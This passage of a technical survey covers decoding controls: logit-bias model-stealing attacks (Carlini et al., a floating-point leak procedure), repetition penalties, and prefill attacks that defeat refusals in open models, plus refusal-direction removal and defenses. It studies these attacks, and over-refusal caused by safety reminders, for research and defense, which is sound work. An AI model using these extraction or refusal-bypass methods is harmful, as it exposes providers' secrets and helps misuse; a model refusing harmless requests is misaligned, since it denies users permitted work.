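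Many substitutions are harmless and hard to notice. In *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a developer banned "Engine" and got the title "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard" instead of "Whispers of the Engine Guru". The developer asked whether the interface could report that a bias had changed the choice. "Guru" also disappeared, though it was not banned, perhaps because the model scored the last word after seeing "Wrench" instead of "Engine".

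### Recovering hidden scores

Logit biases can also expose information that a company wants to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to recover the last layer of commercial models.

In its last step, the network multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits. The hidden dimension, $h$, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits for every prompt are combinations of the matrix's $h$ columns. Someone who collects the full logits for more than $h$ prompts can find $h$ by counting the independent directions in them. Factoring the same logits gives the matrix, except for a transformation of the internal numbers that no outside observer can determine.

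OpenAI's interface did not return logits. It returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias $B$ to push four other tokens into the top five, next to the original favorite $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the reported values, then

$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - B) - y_R$$

because the denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Each query yields four logits relative to $R$, and repeating it with new tokens covers the vocabulary.

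With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full matrix only for the two oldest models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
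| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The matrix is a small part of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because the steps in between are not linear.

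They notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. A developer described the change in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. Biases still influenced which token the model produced but no longer altered the reported log probabilities, so pushing a token into the top five no longer revealed its score. The change also broke the developer's method of pushing a few chosen tokens to the top and reading their probabilities.

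The web post accompanying *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says that such restrictions make the attack more expensive but not impossible, and that companies that never offered biases, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable to it. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can still raise the bias on another token until the model picks that token instead. The bias needed is the difference between the two logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available. Access to biases has also narrowed in other ways. Microsoft documentation from the time of o3 and o4-mini lists the parameter as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models.

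### The floating-point leak

All these methods recover only the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the most likely token under any set of biases, so in exact arithmetic no bias query can reveal that number. Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) that floating-point rounding reveals it.

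Computers store these scores with a limited number of binary digits, so the gap between neighboring values grows with their size. In the common 32-bit format, the gap is $2^{-19}$ just below 32 and $2^{-18}$ just above it. Chen and Gong compare two models with identical probabilities. The top two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in the other. In both models, Chen and Gong add a bias of 2 to the first token and $4 + 3 \times 2^{-21}$ to the second. In exact arithmetic, the second token would then win narrowly in both.

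In the first model the sums are 32 and $32 + 3 \times 2^{-21}$. The excess is three eighths of the gap between 32 and the next floating-point number, so the computer rounds it away and the tokens tie. If the decoder breaks ties in favor of the first token, it outputs that token. In the second model the sums lie just below 32, where the gaps are half as large and the same excess is three quarters of a gap. The computer rounds it up and the decoder outputs the second token, so one output token is enough to distinguish the two models.

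Chen and Gong's full procedure recovers both logits exactly in at most 52 queries:

1. Two queries choose the tokens: the model's favorite, and the one that wins when a bias suppresses the favorite.
2. Up to 23 queries raise the bias on the second token by binary search until it wins, which narrows the difference between the logits to two neighboring values.
3. Three queries near a power of two determine which token wins ties, and this settles the difference.
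4. Up to three queries locate the favorite's logit within a rounding pattern that repeats every four steps.
5. Up to 21 queries find its exact value by another binary search.

The bound assumes greedy decoding, scores that stay the same between queries, and an attacker who already knows a suitable range for those scores. Chen and Gong tested 11 public models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters on 64 prompts each. They picked one range for each model using the true scores from eight other prompts. The method recovered both logits exactly in all 504 cases that fell within the range. In the other 200 cases, it gave 103 wrong answers and left 97 unresolved.

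A broader search tries several ranges and token pairs, which takes more queries. With Qwen3-0.6B running on the researchers' own servers, the search succeeded on all 128 prompts in each of three popular engines, including vLLM, and needed about 118 queries per prompt. It needed 2,428 on GPT-Neo.

The shared part has no effect on ordinary outputs, so an attacker would mainly use it to complete a stolen last layer. Chen and Gong did this for a toy model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens. Finding the shared part took only 1.8% of the queries, and finding the differences between logits took the rest. They did not test a commercial service, where the assumption of stable scores may often fail. When they changed how many requests the computer processed together, the recovered values changed for 15 of 16 prompts.

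The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding biases. Both models in the example then start from 0 and −2, and no later query can distinguish them. In a controlled test, this removed all 2,578 differences that the attack had exploited, whereas subtracting after adding the biases removed none. It also left the greedy choice unchanged for all 9,216 random sets of biases tested. The order matters for other settings too. For example, the effect of a repetition penalty can depend on the offset shared by all the logits, so subtracting the maximum before applying the penalty can change how strongly it acts.

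## Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty works like a logit bias that the decoder recalculates at every step to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Operators use one because language models sometimes repeat the same words until they hit the length limit.

### Why models loop

Loops are most common under greedy decoding. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from AIME, an American high-school math contest. It counted an answer as looping if a sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, small models looped more than large ones (76% of answers for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 37% for one with 32 billion), and most models looped more on harder problems.

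Imperfect learning appears to be one cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason from answers written by a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher. If the student had copied the teacher's probabilities perfectly, the two rates would be about the same. For example, a teacher might take the correct next step with probability 0.7 and go back to restate something with probability 0.3. A student that has not learned which of five possible steps is correct spreads the 0.7 evenly over them, giving each 0.14. Going back is then the most likely option, so greedy decoding always picks it. Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on a path-finding puzzle with these numbers and got loops of this kind. Other networks looped even when no step was hard to learn, because their slight biases toward certain paths persisted from one visit to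 the next.

Loops also reinforce themselves, because a model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase repeats. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) links this to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes another family of explanations, which attribute loops to repetition in the training text. The two are compatible, because repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form and how well they work.

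### The formulas

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) introduced the best-known repetition penalty. When asked for the capital of Australia, a good model ranks Canberra first but also gives some probability to Sydney and Melbourne. Sampling can therefore produce a wrong answer, but greedy decoding can get stuck repeating the same text. As a compromise, *CTRL* proposes decoding greedily, or nearly so, and dividing each previously generated token's logit by a number $\theta$ of about 1.2.

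Division has the wrong effect on negative logits. Dividing −3 by 1.2 gives −2.5, which makes the token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, traces the usual remedy to a bug report of December 2019 to Hugging Face, whose Transformers library many people use to run open models. Since then the rule has been

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ z_i\,\theta & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

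for tokens that have appeared.

OpenAI's interface subtracts instead. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula

$$z_i' = z_i - c_i\,\alpha_f - [c_i > 0]\,\alpha_p$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times token $i$ has appeared in the output so far, and the bracket is 1 if it has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ grows with every use, and the presence penalty $\alpha_p$ applies once. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for a mild effect and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade quality.

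A ban on repeated n-grams, which are runs of $n$ tokens, is stricter than a repetition penalty. If the last $n-1$ tokens have occurred before, the decoder sets the logit of any token that followed them to minus infinity and leaves the other logits unchanged.

### The same penalty on shifted scores

Suppose a token that has already appeared has a logit of 8 and competes with a new token at 7. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities before the penalty, but it can change the effect of the multiplicative penalty. The table gives the probability of the repeated token.

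| | Logits 8 and 7 | Logits −2 and −3 | Logits 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Presence penalty 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first column, the penalty lowers the repeated token's logit from 8 to 6.67, which puts that token behind. In the second, it lowers the logit only from −2 to −2.4, so the token stays ahead. The third column shows what the decoder would receive after Chen and Gong's fix for logit leakage, which puts the top token's logit at exactly 0. Multiplying or dividing 0 leaves it unchanged, so the penalty can never change the greedy choice.

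Training does not fix this offset, and it varies widely between models. Hollows found that, among tokens that had already appeared, 17% had positive logits in GPT-2 and 95% did in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the same penalty setting affects the two models differently. He also ran five models twice, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. The two runs gave identical outputs without a penalty and with a presence penalty of 1. With a repetition penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedy tokens differed. Most of these differences result from a single early change, since two texts that diverge rarely match again, but on four of the models the typical text had diverged within ten tokens.

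Converting the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty also removes the dependence. The Transformers library does this in beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once, but not in ordinary sampling, so the same penalty value has different effects in the two methods. The converted penalty is weak against loops in which the model is confident of each token, because it raises a token's probability to the power $\theta$ before rescaling, and 0.999 to the power 1.3 is still 0.9987. On four of seven models, Hollows could not get the converted penalty to suppress repetition as much as the usual penalty does at 1.15, even with $\theta$ as high as 10.

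### Text that has to repeat itself

JSON must repeat the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout, and a repetition penalty makes them less likely, just as it does the tokens in a loop. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on writing JSON to fit 200 real-world schemas. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. With a penalty of 1.1, 95.5% were valid, and with a penalty of 1.3, 23% were. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 were for schemas that required almost nothing.

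The steep drop follows from the formula. If the correct token has a positive logit $z$ and leads an unpenalized rival by $g$, greedy decoding switches to the rival when

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right)$$

The median top logit that Hollows measured for this model was 24.8. At that logit, a penalty of 1.1 makes the decoder drop a closing bracket unless it is about 10 times as likely as the competing token. With a penalty of 1.3, the bracket has to be about 300 times as likely.

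Milder penalties are enough to harm code generation. At a setting of 1.1, the same model solved 47% of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval, down from 59%. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, argue that looking for repetition token by token also misses the more common problem in code, where the model repeats a structure with different contents. Their decoder uses the programming language's grammar to find such repetition, then lowers the probability of only the tokens that would prolong it.

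Hollows describes subtractive penalties as immune to both problems. They are immune to the offset, but they probably don't spare JSON in general. A presence penalty of 1.5 puts a previously used bracket below any unused token whose logit was less than 1.5 lower, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the bracket appears.

The same reasoning applies to names, numbers and quotations. An amount like 5,000,000 may need the same token of zeros twice, and a story has to keep using its hero's name. In vLLM, the repetition penalty covers tokens in the prompt as well as the output, while the presence and frequency penalties cover only the output. So if a model summarizes a customer's email, the repetition penalty penalizes the tokens of an order number copied from the email even the first time they appear in the summary.

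Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the prompt, so if a model has refused once, the penalty applies to the words of that refusal when the user asks again. A penalty of 1.2 lowers a logit of 20 by 3.3, which cuts that token's odds relative to an unpenalized token by a factor of 28. The model might then comply, or it might just refuse in different words. Neither Hollows nor the other studies of penalties described here measured refusals, so how often the penalty leads a model to comply is unknown.

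Another possible side effect is language mixing. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 to suppress repetition in quantized versions of Qwen3-8B, but warns that higher values may occasionally cause language mixing and slightly worse performance, according to advice reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*. The penalty probably causes mixing by lowering the probability of English words the model has already used, which makes their unused foreign equivalents relatively more likely. The same mechanism made GPT-4o mini write "online" in Russian when a user banned the English word.

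### Long reasoning and the LZ penalty

Reasoning models are the most prone to loops and also write the longest texts, in which common tokens recur hundreds of times. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues at Salesforce tested how well penalties work under these conditions in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (2025). They ran QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on AIME and the science benchmark GPQA, at temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. An answer counted as degenerate if GPT-4o judged it to be a malfunctioning loop and a text search found a passage repeated at least 20 times.

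The frequency penalty failed even at low values. At 0.3, it subtracts 60 from the logit of the period token after 200 appearances, which effectively bans it. QwQ-32B then repeated one token until the penalty on it grew too large, and did the same with another. At the stronger settings, accuracy on AIME fell to zero or close to it.

The repetition penalty did better, but even at its best strength, up to about 4% of answers were still degenerate at low temperatures. The penalty on a token does not grow each time the token is repeated, so a model can keep repeating it. Raising the penalty makes things worse because it keeps the model from using spaces and periods. Across the strengths tested, which went up to 1.5, as many as 87% of QwQ-32B's answers on GPQA were degenerate.

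Ginart and colleagues' alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. Lempel-Ziv compressors save space by replacing a passage that has occurred recently with a pointer to the earlier copy. At each step, the decoder works out how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, and adds a multiple of that number to the token's logit:

$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha\,\Delta_i$$

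A token that continues a long, recent repeat adds almost nothing and gets a $\Delta_i$ of about −1. A token absent from the last 512 tokens gets about +17. Tokens that have appeared on their own fall in between, with a higher $\Delta_i$ the longer ago they appeared.

With $\alpha$ at 0.15, the LZ penalty's full range is 2.7 logits, so it can shift the odds between a looping token and a new one by a factor of 15 at most. A frequency penalty of 0.3 subtracts the same amount after a token has been used nine times, and it grows with each further use. A model deep in a loop often favors the looping token by far more than 15 to 1, so the LZ penalty presumably works by diverting the text before the loop is established.

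The penalty reduced degenerate answers to effectively zero at every temperature, including greedy decoding, without lowering benchmark scores, and slowed generation by at most 0.55%. However, the researchers chose its strength using the same two models they tested it on, and they did not test code or JSON. They expect the penalty to cause problems when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

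### When the loop is the worse failure

An endless loop is useless to the user and wastes the operator's compute until the output reaches the token limit. The recommended limit for Qwen3-8B is 32,768 tokens for most queries. Attackers can also cause loops deliberately, and *LoopGuard* (2026) cites work in which crafted prompts reliably drove models into sustained repetition. Ginart and colleagues documented Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a loop inside the coding tool Cursor, so the problem was not limited to small open models. An operator whose model loops may reasonably accept slightly worse prose to stop it.

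Some models are designed to run with a repetition penalty. vLLM's *Unlimited OCR* gives serving instructions for a model that transcribes documents. They require a ban on repeated 35-token runs because the model was trained for a specific decoding recipe. A narrow ban can also allow legitimate repetition. For example, vLLM's *DeepSeek-OCR Usage Guide* bans repeated 30-token runs within a 90-token window but exempts the tags that open and close table cells.

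Elsewhere, the choice of penalty looks more like trial and error. Qwen's documentation gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a default repetition penalty of 1.05. Qwen later recommended a presence penalty of 1.5 for Qwen3, and AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B* reports the same recommendation for that model's thinking mode. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* lists both penalties as switched off for general tasks in Qwen3.6-27B's thinking mode. A Hugging Face user noticed that the page for another Qwen3.6 model recommended presence penalties of both 1.5 and 2.0 for the same mode, and Qwen later corrected it.

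Default penalties differ between engines. vLLM leaves all three penalties off, while Hollows reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, applies a repetition penalty of 1.1 unless the user changes it. The penalty in llama.cpp looks back only 64 tokens by default. In Hollows's JSON test at a penalty of 1.3, this shorter window cut valid outputs to 12%, compared with 29% when the penalty covered the whole text, because it fell mainly on the brackets and commas just written.

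Penalties also fail to stop loops that do not repeat exact words. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user describes an agent that kept rewriting a finished file and called the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. A repetition penalty of 1.1 seemed to help until the text reached about 30,000 tokens.

vLLM now offers a way to limit the damage without touching the odds. It watches for a short pattern that repeats a set number of times and ends the answer there. The user still gets an incomplete answer, but every token before the cut comes from the same distribution as without the detector.

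### Penalties in training

A developer can also discourage repetition during training, for example by giving repetitive answers lower scores. This changes the model's weights and therefore its trained distribution, so the model can learn to repeat brackets where necessary without repeating whole paragraphs. A decoder penalty applies the same rule to both. Keskar and colleagues noted that they did not use their penalty during training.

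Pipis and colleagues slightly altered the example paths used to train a network on their puzzle, so that the paths favored branches not yet visited. Greedy decoding then stopped looping, and accuracy rose from 44% to 100%. Raising the temperature brought the original network to about 99% without the training change. But a higher temperature was not enough in the version with a hard step, where the network at temperature 1 still needed 67 tokens on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

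## Forced tokens in answers, tool calls and reasoning

A repetition penalty only makes some tokens less likely. Forcing goes further: someone else writes part of the output, and the model continues from there. The chance that a model answers a prompt $x$ with an opening $a$ and then a continuation $b$ is

$$P(a, b \mid x) = P(a \mid x)\,P(b \mid x, a)$$

Forcing the opening sets its probability to 1 and leaves unchanged the probability that harmful help follows it. Suppose a model agrees to a harmful request in one answer out of a million, and gives real help in 80% of the answers that start that way. Forcing the agreement then raises the share of harmful answers from less than one in a million to 80%.

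Forced tokens also have everyday uses. A developer can prefill the opening brace of a JSON object so that the model skips any introduction, or send back an answer that hit the length limit so that the model continues it. A developer can also force a tool call, so that the model calls a function instead of replying in prose. This is useful when a program must extract the same fields from every invoice. With reasoning models, an operator can limit costs by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning once it reaches a set length, or replace that marker with a word like "Wait" to keep the model reasoning.

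### How deep safety training goes

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. This would explain why prefills work, since they skip the tokens that the training changed most. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the pattern. When a model learns from a written refusal, training pushes up each correct token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The first word of a refusal may start with a probability near zero, so it gets almost the full push. Once "I cannot" is in place, even a model without safety training gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so those tokens get only a small push.

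Their proof assumes the later tokens are nearly certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, the average probability rose sharply after the first positions, but only to around 0.5. A token at 0.5 still gets half the full push. Much of that push probably affects the refusal's wording, since a refusal can continue in many ways.

Lyu and colleagues also found a weakness that deeper refusals would not fix. When they inserted a short harmful passage at a random point inside a refusal, the model could continue from that passage even after many tokens of refusing. As a defense, they propose trying several such insertions during training, picking the one most likely to lead to harm, and teaching the model to return to the refusal.

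The position of the text matters as well as its content. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with short texts that imitate the start of a model's reasoning about a harmful request. The stronger version of these texts raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful response, by 3 to 5 percentage points on average when placed at the end of the user's prompt, and by 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's response. The two inputs differ only in whether the text comes before or after the marker that opens the model's turn. Li and colleagues point out that training scores only the tokens after that marker, so a model learns to judge what comes before it and to continue what comes after.

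### Prefill attacks on 50 open models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test of prefilling, which covered 50 open-weight models from six providers and 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, the researchers prepared 115 prefills, five variants of each of 23 strategies. A language model modified not to refuse requests wrote most of them. An attack counted as successful only if two automated judges agreed that the response gave strong practical help. As a baseline, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill.

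Every model was vulnerable, and an attacker who could try all the prefills would get a harmful response to almost every request from nearly all of them. Among six large recent models, the best single strategy worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for most of the others. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Prefilling was not the only cause of harmful responses, since an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one to 83% of the requests when each was tried 115 times without a prefill.

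For reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Most of these models then wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning but often refused in the final answer. The researchers count such cases as successful attacks, which makes sense when the attacker runs the model and can read its reasoning. The success rate would be lower for a service that shows only the final answer.

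OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mostly resisted prefilled reasoning, with a success rate of 25% across all the prefills. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer instead raised the rate to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 96.2%, with drops of 10 to 54 points for almost all strategies. A prefill tailored to GPT-OSS imitated the model's own safety check and concluded that the request was allowed. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered MATH-500 accuracy by only 4.8 points.

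Skipping the reasoning does not seem to be enough to make GPT-OSS comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B still refused nearly all of them in three datasets when it skipped its reasoning, but between 9.5% and 35.2% of its responses were unsafe when their opening was forced as well. The combination apparently works because skipping the reasoning removes the model's chance to recover from a bad opening.

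These results also suggest that the first few tokens don't decide everything, because some agreeable openings worked much better than others. Across the six large models, a generic promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests. Naming the requested task raised this to 47.1%, and the best strategy averaged 73.7%. Recent models can often still refuse after a few compliant words, but they do so less often when the opening is already about the harmful subject. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as compatible with shallow safety training in selected models, but not as proof that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

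Hosted models vary widely in how much prefills affect them. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Li and colleagues used prefills to raise the attack success rate of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.8% to 83.9%, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, and GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 officially accepted prefills, so its result is good evidence of resistance. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence, because the researchers reused the same message format and the service may have treated the prefill as a finished earlier turn. Some providers have since stopped accepting prefills.

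Anyone who has a model's weights can also edit them to remove its refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested edited versions of three models, which gave harmful responses to between 78% and 98% of requests. Prefilling achieved about the same rates with every strategy available. For open models, prefilling therefore mainly makes misuse easier, because the attacker doesn't need to find or make an edited copy.

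### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to make refusal sturdier inside the network. Their starting point is that refusal often depends on a single direction in the model's internal values. One way to find it is to average those values over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. If $h$ is the list of values at some token and $r$ is the direction, then

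$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

removes it. Doing this throughout Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful responses from 2.5% to 92%. Coalson and Hong call such a design fail-open, because when one part fails, the model complies.

Their training method gives the model several independent ways to refuse:

1. An optimizer searches for a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
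2. The method adds this direction to a list and removes every listed direction from the internal values while the model processes harmful training prompts.
3. Training teaches the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its probabilities on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.
4. The cycle repeats, ten times in the main experiments.

After this training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When the training blocked only the newest direction in each round, the rate reached 97%, because the model could keep relying on the earlier ones.

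The researchers then forced the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer on five models. The average attack success rate was 49.6% before the training and 21.7% after it. Llama-3-8B accounted for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points, because its rate was still 83.5% to 87.5%. Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B stayed at or below 5.5%.

Llama-3-8B had also been the most resistant of the five models to attacks through the prompt, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. Evidently, having several routes to refusal does not guarantee that any of them works after a compliant opening. One likely reason is that the training examples begin with the refusal, so the model is never trained to refuse after it has started to comply. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on forced openings. They tested no reasoning models. In the prefilling test, they compared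 their method only with the original models, so it is unclear whether it works better than defenses that train directly on forced openings.

### When the model must call a tool

A developer can require a model to call a tool, and can specify which one. The decoder can ensure this by forcing the tokens that open the call and masking any token that would break the format of the call's arguments.

Suppose a support agent is forced to call a refund tool, which needs an order number and an amount, but the customer hasn't given an order number. Normally the model would ask for it, but the forced call prevents it from asking in an ordinary reply. It may well invent a number, because the calls it saw in training probably almost always had complete arguments. If the format allows, it can instead leave the field empty or write "unknown". Unless the schema also dictates the text of free-text fields,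 the model can put its question or refusal in one, such as "reason for refund", though the software may never read that text. If the developer requires a call but not a particular tool, the model can choose a harmless one, such as looking up the customer's account.

An invented order number is more dangerous in a tool call than in prose, because a program acts on it. The number may have the right format, pass every automatic check, and may belong to another customer. A developer can avoid this by requiring the call only once the information is available, or by adding tools that let the model ask a question or decline.

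Unlike a harmful prefill, the opening tokens of a forced tool call are neutral, so they do not commit the model to agreeing with anything. But after a prefill the model can still write "but I can't help with that", while inside a call every token has to be part of an argument. Because of these differences, success rates from the prefill studies, which tested text answers, are weak evidence about tool calls. Researchers could test tool calls directly by sending the same requests with the call optional and with it required, then counting the invented arguments and the refusals hidden in text fields.

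### Reasoning cut short or drawn out

Models can often answer correctly even when their reasoning is cut short. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut off models' reasoning and inserted a sentence telling them to answer. Keeping the first three quarters of the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, and with only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Some wrong answers became right. Part of the loss may come from making the model answer abruptly. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), models forced to answer after 1,500 tokens of reasoning were right 71.7% of the time, but a separate model that read the same unfinished reasoning chose the right answer 75.8% of the time.

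The effects on safety can be much larger. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models in three ways. They forced it to be empty, forced a short statement that the question needed little thought, or kept replacing the end marker until the model had reasoned for much longer. The table shows the share of safe responses under greedy decoding for two of the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts.

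| Model and dataset | Normal | Empty | Short | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, StrongREJECT | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| R1-70B, StrongREJECT | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |

Some of this gain comes from how the study measured safety. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning together with the answer, and empty reasoning contains nothing unsafe. When they judged the two parts separately on StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses from the R1 family combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. Still, only 63.5% of the answers were safe on their own, so most of the improvement is probably real. But emptying the reasoning removes what people use these models for. The length of the reasoning cannot fully explain the improvement, because extending it also made responses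 somewhat safer.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens and found little effect on refusals. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. More reasoning did help against prompt injection, where material the model is processing contains instructions it should ignore. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time with the lowest limit and 75% with the highest. However, all the tests used a repetition penalty of 1.15, which affects more tokens as the reasoning grows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

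Longer reasoning was also more likely to contain harmful content. When only the reasoning was judged, the models' refusal rates fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit on reasoning length rose. The trade-off in raising the limit therefore depends on whether the operator shows users the reasoning.

More reasoning can help a model refuse requests whose harm is not obvious at first. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through long documents, so that a model had to work out the aim before it could refuse. Models refused more often with more reasoning effort, but they still gave some unsafe responses. A reasoning limit that seems safe on openly harmful requests could be too short for these.

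Studies that switch reasoning on and off disagree about its effect on safety, even within one model family. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but the smallest and largest ones less safe. Li and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses on SORRY-Bench from 7.0% to 21.9%, or to 13.3% counting only the final answers. The studies used different prompts and measures, so a company would have to test its own model with its own limit.

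Another approach is to insert safety reminders into the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests three such methods on four open models. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, the most effective method placed a short safety statement at the start of the reasoning. It cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. The reminder seems to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

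### What a forced answer reveals about the model

There is a good case for treating forced answers as evidence of a model's dispositions. The same weights produce forced and unforced answers, and the probabilities after a rare opening are part of the trained distribution. Across ten million harmful requests, a one-in-a-million opening would occur about ten times without an attacker forcing it. Models also react very differently to the same treatment, as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a prefill test measures a real property of the models.

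The best counterargument is that a safety-trained model that continues a forced agreement may be completing a familiar pattern. Qi and colleagues' base models, which had no safety training, almost stopped giving harmful answers when forced to open with an apology. Few people would conclude that those models were disposed to refuse, since they were completing a familiar pattern too.

Researchers can partly measure whether a model is inclined to refuse before anyone intervenes. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values at the first token of the reasoning, and it predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. They also kept only the first 20% of the reasoning and generated eight answers from each fragment. Answers from the same fragment mostly agreed on whether to refuse, with an average variation no greater than that of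 a 95-to-5 split. This experiment also forces tokens, but the model wrote them itself, so the results are better evidence of normal behavior than results from an attacker's prefill.

What harmful text indicates about a model also depends on whether its opening was forced. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that when models' own reasoning turned harmful, their final answers tended to become more harmful too. But in Struppek and colleagues' tests, models often refused after harmful reasoning that began with a prefill. Harmful reasoning written without a prefill may indicate that the model was already inclined to comply with the request, while forced reasoning doesn't indicate this.

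Evaluators could make prefill tests easier to interpret by reporting how likely the model was to write the opening itself. If the model writes the opening once in a hundred tries, a harmful answer after it is a fault that ordinary users will run into. If the model would write it only once in a trillion tries, the answer mostly shows what the model knows and how it continues a text, which matters for safety mainly when someone else can force the tokens.

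## How constrained decoding distorts a model's choices

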